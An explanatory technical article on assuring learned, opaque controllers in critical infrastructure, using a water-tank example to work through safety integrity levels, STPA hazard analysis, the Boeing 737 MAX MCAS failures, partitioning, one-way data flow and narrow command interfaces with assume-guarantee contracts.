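# Verifying and Validating AI Controllers in Critical Infrastructure When Some Components Are Opaque

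## Control systems, verification and components whose workings are unknown

Power grids, water works, reactors and cooling systems run on automatic controllers, devices that measure a physical process and adjust it without human intervention. Engineers call this process the plant, such as a tank of water or a section of grid. Traditionally, an engineer wrote the controller's rule. In a learned controller, some or all of the commands come from a model trained on data or by trial and error. Such a model is usually an opaque component, meaning that people can observe its behaviour but cannot derive it from an understanding of the model's design.

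Before a controller goes into service, engineers try to verify and validate it. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification. Validation means showing that meeting the specification makes the system safe and useful in its real surroundings. Both have long relied on engineers knowing why a design works, which they don't know for an opaque component.

### The control loop

In a control loop, a sensor measures some property of the plant and sends the reading to the controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, the set point, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve, a breaker or a motor. The actuator changes the plant, and the sensor measures again. This cycle can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, according to the 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) from NIST, the US standards institute. OT is the hardware and software that monitor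 and control physical processes. Because the controller and plant form a closed loop, a slightly wrong command alters the measurement that the next command depends on.

Take a tank with a floor area A of 50 square metres. The controller sets the inflow to the usual outflow plus a correction K of 0.1 cubic metres per second for every metre by which the level falls short of its set point. If e is the shortfall, then

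A · de/dt = −K · e, so e(t) = e(0) · exp(−K·t/A)

A/K is 500 seconds, so a shortfall of half a metre shrinks to about 18 centimetres in that time. If consumers draw an extra 0.02 cubic metres per second, the level settles 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 metres low. These calculations are about the simplest example of a design argument. An engineer can do them from the design before construction, and the results hold for every starting level at which the valve still has room to move.

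### The layers above the loop

A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, typically runs a loop like this one. A distributed control system (DCS) supervises many loops on one site. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system does the same over long distances, for pipelines or transmission lines. Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort this equipment and the office networks above it into levels, from 0 for field devices to 5 for the enterprise network.

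*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) places uses of AI at each level. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Uses of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models or spotting deviations |
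| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS, operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives, production management | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
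| 4 and 5: enterprise | Business networks | Workflow optimisation with language models and AI agents, threat detection across office and plant data |

Predictive models dominate levels 0 to 3, and language models dominate levels 4 and 5. In most of the entries, the model's output is advice to a person. At level 1, however, it can reach an actuator within one cycle. The agencies advise against active control without a human in the loop and against using language models for safety decisions. The list mixes established uses with potential ones and gives no counts, so it shows where such models fit but not how common they are. CISA reports that vendors increasingly build AI into their devices, such as models that predict grid frequency, so an owner may also acquire a model without intending to.

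The distinction between advice and control is less sharp than it appears in the table. If operators accept a model's recommended set point every time, the model controls the plant, though more slowly than if it changed the set point directly.

### Failures and the system that catches them

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the field's standard terms "fault", "error" and "failure". A fault is a mistake in design or implementation, or a broken part, and it may lie dormant for years. Once active, it produces an error, which is an incorrect value somewhere in the system's internal state. If nothing corrects the error, the system departs from its specified or expected behaviour, and that departure is a failure. Suppose a technician enters the wrong scaling factor for the tank's level sensor, which is a fault. The controller then stores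 a level of 2.0 metres when the water is at 2.9, which is an error, and keeps the valve open until the tank overfills, which is a failure. The failure of a part counts as a fault in the larger system that contains it.

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions in the system's surroundings. For example, an overfull tank above an electrical switchroom is a hazard even when nothing spills.

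Plants that can hurt people usually have a separate system for such states, called a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and final elements (valves or switches), and it brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. On the tank, this could be a float switch near the rim that shuts a second inlet valve. NIST says these systems are often independent of the ordinary control system, so that the protection still works if the control system fails, though some modern products combine the two.

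The safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often a safety function may fail. IEC (2003), the first edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard 61511 for the process industries, measures this in two ways. A function in demand mode acts only when something else has gone wrong, so the standard uses the probability that it fails when needed. A dangerous failure of a function in continuous mode can create a hazard without any other failure, so the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

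| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it cuts risk | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the tank's owner will tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. IEC does not let designers assume that an ordinary control system, one that nobody built to the standard, fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour. That is about 0.088 times a year, or once in 11 years. Then

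overflows per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand
1/5,000 = 0.088 × 0.0023

The float switch and its valve can be allowed to fail on at most about one demand in 440, which requires SIL 2. The multiplication assumes that the two systems fail independently, so a common-cause failure, such as one power fault that stops both, would invalidate the result.

The standard is equally strict when the ordinary control system serves as a layer of protection. Designers may credit it with reducing risk only by a factor of less than 10. A learned controller that takes over ordinary control therefore fills a role for which the standard already allows little credit for reducing risk.

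### What nobody knows about a trained network

In conventional assurance, engineers state requirements for what should happen in the plant and validate that meeting them would keep it safe. They then derive a specification for the control system and verify that it satisfies the requirements. Finally, they verify that the implementation meets the specification and that anything extra in it, such as unused parts of a software library, does no harm. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that engineers must explain why each of these claims holds in all circumstances.

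Suppose a neural network replaces the tank's single number K. It has three inputs (level, outflow and time of day), two hidden layers of 64 units each, and one output, the valve command. This network is tiny by current standards, but it has 4,481 adjustable numbers, mostly weights. In one sense nothing about it is hidden, because every number is stored in a file and an engineer can compute the exact valve command for any input and get the same answer each time.

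The engineer cannot reason from the network's weights to a statement about every water level, as was possible with the numbers in K. A training procedure adjusted all the weights together until the outputs scored well on the examples or in the simulator, so nobody chose any single weight for a reason. Engineers hope that a network that works on the training examples will work on all similar cases, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method to guarantee this. In their June 2025 revision, they acknowledge progress in linking clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but judge it some way short of the understanding that assurance requires. In a controller, for example, labelling a neuron does not put a bound on the water level. CISA also lists lack of explainability among the risks of AI in OT because it makes errors harder to diagnose and correct, which lengthens recovery.

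Engineers can specify what a system must do without understanding how its network works, and this is easier for control systems than for some other uses of machine learning. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe's paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, argues that conventional assurance depends on "actionable specifications", which take a checkable form: if condition ψ holds and the system runs, it ends in a state where condition φ holds. Nobody can write φ for a network that classifies pictures of birds, because the only available definition of a hummingbird is a large set of examples. For the tank, φ is that the level stays below three metres. Goodloe adds that even when the learned component has no such specification, engineers can sometimes specify safe operation in terms of the rest of the system.

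### Software of uncertain pedigree

Engineers faced a milder version of this problem when they began to buy software instead of writing it. *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, summarises a 2001 study for the UK Health and Safety Executive on libraries, operating systems and complete PLCs. These products usually arrive as black boxes, with little design documentation and often with functions the buyer does not need. Buyers cannot always refuse them. Energiforsk's *Software Certification in Nuclear I&C Components* (2022) warns that nuclear operators may find no instrument without software on the market, and that a custom-built one may cost too much.

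Many of the remedies that Bishop and colleagues propose are architectural, such as isolating the component, wrapping it in an interface that blocks its unneeded features, checking its results for credibility, and putting an independent interlock outside it. Their example is DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises on safety measures for explosive dusts and depends on Microsoft Windows, a Prolog system and a C++ compiler. Its target was SIL 2, at most one dangerous result in 100 consultations. For each bought-in part, the safety case names the dangerous failure and the defence against it. For example, statistical tests of the finished program guard against faulty code produced by the Prolog system. The precedent is encouraging but limited. DUST-EXPERT only gives advice, and a user can see when Windows has frozen, whereas a controller in a closed loop keeps acting on the plant while people work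 out what is wrong.

One argument in favour of bought-in software carries over badly. Wide use exposes faults, and the vendor removes them. A theory that Bishop and Bloomfield developed in the 1990s turns this into a worst-case bound on the mean time to failure (MTTF) after a usage time t:

MTTF(t) ≥ e·t / (N·d)

Here N is the number of faults at release, d is the number of times the software fails before someone fixes the fault responsible, and e is the constant 2.718. With 20 faults and immediate fixes, 1,000 years of accumulated use guarantee a mean time to failure of at least 136 years. If the vendor then ships new functions with five new faults, the guaranteed minimum after ten years of use since the upgrade is just under five and a half years.

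The formula assumes that a programmer can remove faults one at a time without changing the rest of the code. A trained network has no such list of faults. Its developers normally correct it by training it further, which changes many weights at once, so the result is more like a new release than a bug fix. An assessor also has less to examine in a network, which contains only weights, than in bought-in software, which had designers and whose source code someone can pay to analyse for a demanding application.

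### Guarding the component or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two strategies. From the dependability perspective, engineers trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are simpler components that check its commands or the plant's state and can override it. From the trustworthiness perspective, they seek assurance of the learned part itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal restrictions and automated examination.

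Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, since demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take around 115,000 years of failure-free running. Conventional engineering therefore also relies on understanding how a system works. When engineers don't understand a learned component, they can put it behind a guard that is simple enough to understand. A strong claim about the whole system then needs only weak assumptions about the learned component. Nuclear plants already use similar layers, although with conventional software throughout. An operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it inside a safe envelope, and a shutdown system provides the safety guarantee.

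The case for assuring the learned component rests on the limits of guards. A guard needs a reliable picture of the world. For a self-driving car, conventional software can build only a crude one, so a conventional guard brakes late and hard, or unnecessarily. Learned perception could detect trouble earlier and allow a gentler response, but then someone has to assure the perception. This argument is much weaker for a water works, where an ordinary instrument measures the level. Another argument still holds for processes that, as IEC notes, have a safe state only while something keeps controlling them. Shutting a valve protects a tank, but a grid operator cannot protect a region by cutting off its power. In such processes, the guard must hand over to a backup controller that can keep the plant running, and if the backup performs worse, each handover reduces performance.

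Bloomfield and Rushby write as advocates of the dependability approach and invite others to make the fuller case for trustworthiness. They complain that trustworthiness work often misjudges both the potential harms and the confidence needed to rule them out, and they call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. Their criticism covers systems from self-driving cars to general-purpose language models, so it probably applies less to a controller with 4,481 parameters. Goodloe, who is no enthusiast either, finds that proof techniques work very well on small examples but are hard to scale.

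In practice the two perspectives are ends of a spectrum, and an owner has to choose how much credit to give the learned part. Suppose the tank's owner gives the learned controller no credit, and it drives the water towards the rim once a month. Demands on the safety function then come more than once a year, so IEC recommends the continuous scale, on the ground that the overflow rate can never exceed the safety function's rate of dangerous failure. One overflow in 5,000 years is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which means SIL 3 instead of SIL 2. The required level rises no further, however badly the controller behaves, provided the safety function is independent of it and acts in time. But the float switch would shut off the tank's supply twelve times a year, and few owners would put up with that for long. Even when evidence about the learned part is far too weak to support the safety claim, it can support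 the claim that such shutdowns will be rare enough to live with.

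## Turning hazards into limits that can be checked

Before engineers can guard a learned controller or prove anything about it, they have to state what the plant must never do, precisely enough for a machine to check. They do this by working back from the harm they want to prevent.

For example, suppose a learned controller turns the pump for a town's water tank on and off. The water level must stay above 2 metres, the reserve for fighting fires, and below 10 metres, where the tank overflows. The pump can raise the level by up to 0.5 metres a minute and consumers can lower it by up to 0.2, so at full flow the level still rises by 0.3 metres a minute under the heaviest demand. The pump takes two minutes to start or stop. The controller issues one command a minute, and the level sensor can be off by up to 0.2 metres in either direction.

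### Eight steps, most of them outside the controller

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) summarizes the engineering of critical systems, such as aircraft flight control, in eight steps.

| Step | What engineers produce | On the tank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Environment | A description of the surroundings, including sensors and how they fail, other systems and people | Demand, pump, sensor, operators, fire brigade |
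| 2. System requirements | What the system should bring about in those surroundings | Consumers always have water |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Circumstances that could lead to harm | Overflow, missing fire reserve |
| 4. Safety requirements | Constraints, tolerable failure rates, layers of defence | Level between 2 and 10 metres, and how rarely it may stray |
| 5. Requirements validation | Reasons to believe that the safety requirements deal with every hazard | Evidence that 2 metres of water is enough for a fire |
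| 6. System specification | How the system will work | Level reading in, pump command out, once a minute |
| 7. Implementation and verification | The working system, and a demonstration that it meets the safety requirements | The trained network and whatever surrounds it |
| 8. Assurance case | An argument that all of the above is sufficient | The basis for permission to operate |

In practice, engineers go back and forth between the steps because safeguards bring their own hazards. For example, a fire-suppression system can fail, and the tank's overflow pipe can clog. Programmers may also discover an unforeseen danger, in which case the systems engineers add it to the hazards and validate the requirements again.

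Engineers can complete the first five steps for the tank without knowing how the network works internally. Its opacity makes specification and verification difficult. General-purpose language models are harder to handle because their developers don't know where the models will be used, which leaves the first five steps to whoever builds the application. Bloomfield and Rushby also criticize "Guaranteed Safe AI", a proposal to verify AI systems against a formal specification and a model of the world, for covering only three of the eight steps. It doesn't explicitly include hazard analysis, requirements validation or the assurance case, which they consider the hardest steps and the most likely to fail.

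Their evidence comes from aviation. They write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, although the industry relies mainly on code reviews, testing and static analysis (automated examination of code without running it). They attribute all modern aircraft failures to faults in requirements validation, which they say sometimes result from a misunderstanding of the operating environment, a missed hazard or an organisational failing. They base this on long experience and give no count of accidents. The category is also broad, since almost any surprise looks like a missing requirement in hindsight.

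The record comes from software that engineers understand, so it only partly applies to learned components. In their longer report on dependability, Bloomfield and Rushby call current machine-learned systems a significant source of component failure. A learned controller probably adds a verification problem to the existing validation problem.

### STPA on the tank

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards and their causes. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed it, treats safety as a control problem in which accidents happen when nothing enforces the constraints that keep a system safe, even if no part has broken. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the method into four steps, and analysts derive constraints as they work through the steps.

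Analysts begin with losses, meaning anything that the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. For the tank these are injury, damage to property and interruption of the supply. Next come the hazards, which must be states of the whole system. The tank has two:

- H-1: the water level is above 10 metres.
- H-2: the water level is below 2 metres.

H-2 names the water level rather than a fire because engineers can control only the level. A stuck sensor doesn't belong on the list because it is a cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas exclude component failures at this stage because naming them early makes analysts overlook other causes. They also ban the word "unsafe" from the descriptions because a hazard should specify which conditions are unsafe. Inverting each hazard gives a system-level constraint. Here, the water level must not exceed 10 metres and must not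 fall below 2 metres. Both constraints would be the same if a float valve or a person ran the pump.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with commands running down and feedback running up. Operators are at the top and can switch the controller off. The controller sends "run" or "stop" to the pump, the pump fills the tank, and the sensor reports the level to the controller. Drawing this can expose a flaw before any further analysis. On this tank, nothing reports whether the pump has started, so a controller designed on the assumption that its last command worked would be wrong whenever the pump failed to respond.

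In the third step of STPA, analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. In HAZOP, an older method, analysts use prompt words such as "late", "wrong" or "absent". STPA uses four types of unsafe control action, a list that Leveson and Thomas describe as provably complete.

| Type | Example for the command "run" | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
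| Not given | The controller does not command "run" while the level is near 2 metres and falling | H-2 |
| Given | The controller commands "run" while the level is near 10 metres | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller commands "run" only after the level has fallen too far for the pump's two-minute start | H-2 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller keeps commanding "run" until the pump can no longer stop in time | H-1 |

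The context must be the plant's true state, not the state shown in the controller's data. Analysts list an unsafe action even when a safeguard against it exists, because the safeguard may fail.

In the fourth step, analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. The controller may break down, its rule may be faulty, another controller may send it a harmful instruction, or its estimate of the plant's state may be wrong. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's automatic brakes stay off during landing because the anti-skid system briefly stops the wheels and the brake controller takes a wheel speed of zero to mean that the aircraft is parked. A correct command may also not be carried out, as when the tank's pump keeps running after a "stop" command. For security, analysts also ask how an attacker could produce the same signals.

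There is no proof that these scenarios are complete. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposed a more formal way to build them, partly because beginners get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. For an opaque controller, analysts can often record only that a bad command might occur, not why.

### Putting numbers on the constraints

Inverting an unsafe action gives a constraint on the controller, such as "do not command 'run' when the level is near 10 metres". A machine cannot check this constraint until engineers replace "near" with a number, which they have to get from the physics of the plant. Leveson and Thomas leave such numbers open in their examples.

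Suppose the controller leaves the pump running at some reading. Its next chance to stop the pump comes a minute later, and the pump then needs two more minutes. If nobody draws water and the pump delivers its full flow to the end, the level rises 1.5 metres in that time, and it may have been 0.2 metres above the reading to begin with. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, with demand in place of the pump:

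highest reading at which the pump may run = 10 − 0.2 − 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 8.3 m

lowest reading at which the pump may stay off = 2 + 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 2.8 m

The command must be "stop" above 8.3 metres and "run" below 2.8 metres. Between those limits, either command is safe for another minute. A few lines of conventional code can check this rule, and engineers can enforce it with a guard that overrides the controller.

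The scenarios also require further constraints. If the sensor sticks at 6 metres, a pump at full flow fills the tank from that level in eight minutes when there is no demand, and every command satisfies the 8.3-metre rule. A second sensor makes it possible to check for this fault. Two sensors that each err by at most 0.2 metres can differ by at most 0.4 metres, so a larger difference shows that at least one is faulty, but not which one. Stopping the pump is a reasonable response if the true level is 6 metres, because the heaviest demand would take 20 minutes to lower the water to the fire reserve, but from 2.6 metres it would take three minutes.

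### Operating envelopes

These limits hold only under the conditions assumed in calculating them. The permitted levels and those conditions (demand, pump delay, command interval and sensor error) together form the tank's operating envelope, the set of plant states and surroundings in which engineers claim the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby call the permitted region a viability domain. Their example is a nuclear plant, whose protection envelope limits pressure, temperature, neutron flux and flow without detailed sensing of the core. They compare this with monitoring an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate.

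A few external measurements are enough because the hazard is a state of the plant, and the controller can change that state only through its commands. The tank's controller has two commands, and the pump and the consumers limit what either can do in three minutes. The calculation doesn't depend on the network, so the result is 8.3 metres regardless of the network's size or how badly it was trained.

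This reasoning works only if instruments can measure the hazard, there is a known limit on how fast the plant can approach it, and some action can reverse the approach in time. A level gauge cannot detect contaminated water, for example, and some power grid hazards arise across the network and cannot be detected from any one site. The margins also take up 2.5 of the tank's 8 metres, and only a better sensor, a faster pump or more frequent commands can recover some of that space.

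An envelope is also valid only if its assumptions hold. If a burst main drains the tank at 0.4 metres a minute instead of 0.2, a pump that stays off at a reading of 2.8 metres can let the true level drop to 1.4 before it starts. Verifying the controller against the 2.8-metre rule could not reveal this problem, because every component would have met its specification and the mistake would be in the assumed drain rate.

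### What STPA has found in learned systems

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted the method to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. It flew a simulated delivery drone through a forest. Because they could not break the network into parts, they divided the mission into phases (flight to a point, avoiding obstacles, landing) and looked for unsafe actions by disturbing the drone in each phase. They report how often it got past a single tree in different winds:

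| Wind (metres per second) | Success |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

From this they limited operation to speeds of up to 4.5 metres per second and obstacles like those in training. They found these limits by experiment instead of deriving them from physics, and the limits are much weaker than the tank's. They plotted 20 flight paths per condition. A 95% success rate over 20 flights means one failure, and a drone that failed one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of failing no more than once.

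Their more useful finding is that even without wind, when every flight succeeded, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metre minimum set in the analysis. Anyone who looked only at the success rate would have missed this. The team planned to retrain the drone with more wind and a penalty for flying too close, but has not published results. They also warn that the method may not find every dangerous scenario.

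STPA has also been used on systems less closely related to control. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied it to a learned system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and in both cases found previously unrecognised hazards in how people and institutions used the systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot on service reliability, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, although the comparison is with no analysis, not with another method. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. So far there is fair evidence that STPA finds hazards people had missed, but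 little evidence of how many it fails to find.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Bloomfield and Rushby's example of failed requirements validation is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX, which was software with no learned parts. The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engines tended to push the nose up further. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

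The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original design of MCAS. In manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down when the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, according to the *Final Committee Report* by the Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation Committee.

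MCAS had a limit, known as its authority, on how far each activation could move the stabiliser. Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016 to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on changes that significantly increased MCAS's power to lower the nose, as reported in AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). FAA flight-test staff knew of the revision, but certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not, according to Courthouse News.

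Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". After the revision, it tested again in a simulator and kept that class. The class determines how strict the design requirements are. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure in a civil aircraft, so a "catastrophic" classification would have ruled out dependence on one sensor.

Boeing based the classification on assumptions about pilots, as FAA guidance allowed. It assumed that they would readily recognise the problem, counter it with normal control movements and no exceptional skill, trim away the extra force at once, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Its engineers tested these assumptions by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would and observing how pilots responded, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. Such a fault also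 makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB found that Boeing had never evaluated how pilots would respond to the stabiliser movement and all these warnings together.

Boeing also had evidence against the assumption that pilots would respond quickly. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing never told the FAA, its customers or MAX pilots about this result. The committee's staff also quote minutes from 2013 in which a Boeing employee warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact". Boeing replied that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators and customers by name, as a new system.

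On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Indonesian investigators found that the sensor was a badly calibrated replacement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, the crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed again. Near the end of the flight, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few activations, and all 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the electric trim after several activations and landed safely.

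On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew switched off the electric trim, but the nose was already trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest that the trim was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

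The NTSB, working from the preliminary accident reports, describes no coding error. MCAS responded to its input as Boeing had designed it to, so it would have passed even a perfect verification against its specification. According to HSToday, the inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA's guidance had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, reported that a panel of international regulators found that the certification documents never evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function".

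The same mistake is easy to make on the tank. A rule that no pump run may add more than 1 metre still allows four runs in a quiet night to raise the level from 6 metres to 10. A limit on the level itself also covers repeated runs. Boeing's revision corrected the mistake on the MAX with two rules that a machine can check. According to Air101 (2019), the FAA's deputy head told Congress that MCAS would not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it could act only once until the problem was completely resolved. Comparing the sensors still does not reveal an error when both are wrong by the same amount. No rule in software could settle how pilots respond to several alarms at once, so the NTSB asked the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots' responses and to write those methods into its certification rules.

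## Separating the learned component from the safety functions

A rule such as "stop the pump above 8.3 metres" protects the tank only if something enforces it when the learned controller behaves incorrectly. If the rule runs on the same computer as the learned controller, a crash in one can stop the other. Isolation means that no fault in the learned component can stop a safety function from working. This includes faults nobody has thought of, which testing bad commands one at a time can't rule out, so engineers have to show isolation from the design.

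Suppose the town's tank has two float switches. The upper one must trip at 9 metres or lower, because the pump takes two minutes to stop and can add a metre in that time. The lower one must start the pump at 2.4 metres or higher, before heavy demand draws on the fire reserve. To show isolation, engineers trace each chain from float to relay to pump motor and list everything it shares with the learned controller, such as power, wiring, processor time, memory, clocks, network links, the pump itself and the technician's laptop. For each item, they must show either that the learned controller cannot affect it or that losing the item leaves the tank safe.

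### Separate computers and partitions

The simplest way to shorten the list is to share less. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) describes how aircraft makers traditionally gave the autopilot, the autothrottle and other functions a computer system each. Faults rarely spread because the systems shared little. However, a large airliner could need up to 50 processors for its major functions, all requiring space, power, cooling and maintenance. For the tank, separation would mean one computer for the network, a PLC for the level rule, and float switches wired straight to the pump's relay. These cost little compared with a water tower, so a plant owner has less reason than an aircraft maker to economise on computers.

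When functions share a computer, a faulty one can monopolise the processor, overwrite the others' memory or send commands to their actuators. Partitioning prevents this by using hardware to block each program's access to memory outside its own region and by running programs on a fixed timetable. ARINC 653, an aviation standard first published in 1997, provides both protections through static allocation, as *Beyond Source Compatibility* (2026) explains.

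Suppose a timetable repeats every 100 milliseconds and gives 60 to the network, 30 to communications and 10 to the level rule. If the network's program gets stuck in a loop, a timer ends its turn after 60 milliseconds, and the level rule still runs on schedule. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026) lists the drawbacks of such timetables. The processor sits idle when a program finishes early, and an urgent event must wait until the program that handles it gets its next slot. Here the level rule might wait 90 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a pump that takes two minutes to stop, but a protective relay on a power line may have to react faster.

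Partitioning also depends on the software that enforces it. Rushby points out that if a minimal kernel does this job and each partition has its own operating-system services, the separation relies only on the kernel and the hardware beneath it. A separation kernel uses this idea. It keeps partitions apart except for channels that the designers have declared, and it is small enough for people to attempt proofs about it. Such proofs are worthwhile because they can expose flaws. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) reports a formal model of the ARINC 653 services that pass messages between partitions on multicore processors. Verification exposed two violations of the information-flow rules, which the researchers then fixed. According to a passage of ARINC 653 quoted by the tool vendor Rapita Systems, compliance with the standard does not assure robust partitioning.

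A neural network may read large numbers of weights from memory in every cycle, which can slow programs on other cores that share the memory bus. *Jiao* (2026), a study of robot software, describes hypervisors (programs that run several operating systems on one machine) that give each partition its own cores, memory and devices. In its tests, isolation substantially reduced the variation in cycle time of a loop that ran 1,000 times a second. But dedicated cores can still compete for the bus. Rushby stresses that partitioning gives no protection against failure of the processor itself. If the processor burns out, the network and the level rule both stop, so the float switches should not depend on that processor.

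### One-way data flow

Some learned components only need to monitor the plant. For these, CISA prefers designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network, and it recommends one-way transfer where the data goes on to business networks. A data diode physically enforces one-way transfer, with a light source on the plant's side of an optical fibre, a detector on the other side and no path back. Neither a bad model nor an intruder on the far side can reach the pump through that link. Because the receiver cannot acknowledge messages or request missing data, the sender has to number its messages so that the receiver can detect gaps.

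A diode also works between the float switches and the learned controller. The controller can then detect that a switch has tripped but cannot send anything to the switch.

One-way data flow almost completely isolates a model that only gives advice, unless an operator types every recommendation into the control screen and so becomes the return path. A learned controller that runs the pump needs a return path, but engineers can make it narrow.

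### A narrow command interface

The tank's controller needs to send only one of two commands, once a minute, so engineers can replace a general network connection with a small conventional program that requests one message in a fixed format and ignores everything else.

This interface has a range check that rejects anything other than "run" or "stop". On a plant with a valve, the same check would reject an opening of 140%. A rate-of-change check allows only one switch between "run" and "stop" in five minutes, because frequent starts overheat a motor. A timing check detects a missing answer. Freshness needs a separate check because a message can arrive on time and still be old. If the network's program crashes just after writing "run", the interface could read that same "run" every minute without detecting a fault. Each message therefore carries the number of the request it answers and the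 age of the level reading it is based on.

Old readings also reduce the room for manoeuvre. The limits of 8.3 and 2.8 metres assumed a current reading. If it can be 30 seconds old, the level may have moved in the meantime:

highest reading at which the pump may run = 8.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 8.05 m

lowest reading at which the pump may stay off = 2.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.9 m

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend recording such conditions in an assume-guarantee contract. It states what a component may assume about its inputs and what its outputs must satisfy. When an assumption fails, the component should report an "unknown" or degraded status instead of passing on a guess. A contract for the tank could look like this:

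| Term | Condition | If it is broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption: level | Two sensors, each within 0.2 m of the true level and at most 0.4 m apart; readings no older than 30 seconds | Controller reports "unknown"; interface ignores its commands; float switches alone run the pump; alarm to operators |
| Assumption: demand | Consumers lower the level by at most 0.2 m a minute | Controller reports "degraded"; backup controller runs the pump; operators look for a burst main |
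| Guarantee: range | The command is "run" or "stop" | Interface discards the message |
| Guarantee: rate of change | At most one change of command in five minutes | Interface keeps the old command while the reading is between 2.9 and 8.05 m |
| Guarantee: timing | An answer within five seconds of each request | Backup controller decides for that minute |
| Guarantee: freshness | Current request number, and a reading no older than 30 seconds | Interface discards the message |

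When a message is discarded, the backup controller takes over the pump for that minute. After three discarded messages in an hour, it keeps control until an operator intervenes. The interface enforces the level limits whatever the message contains.

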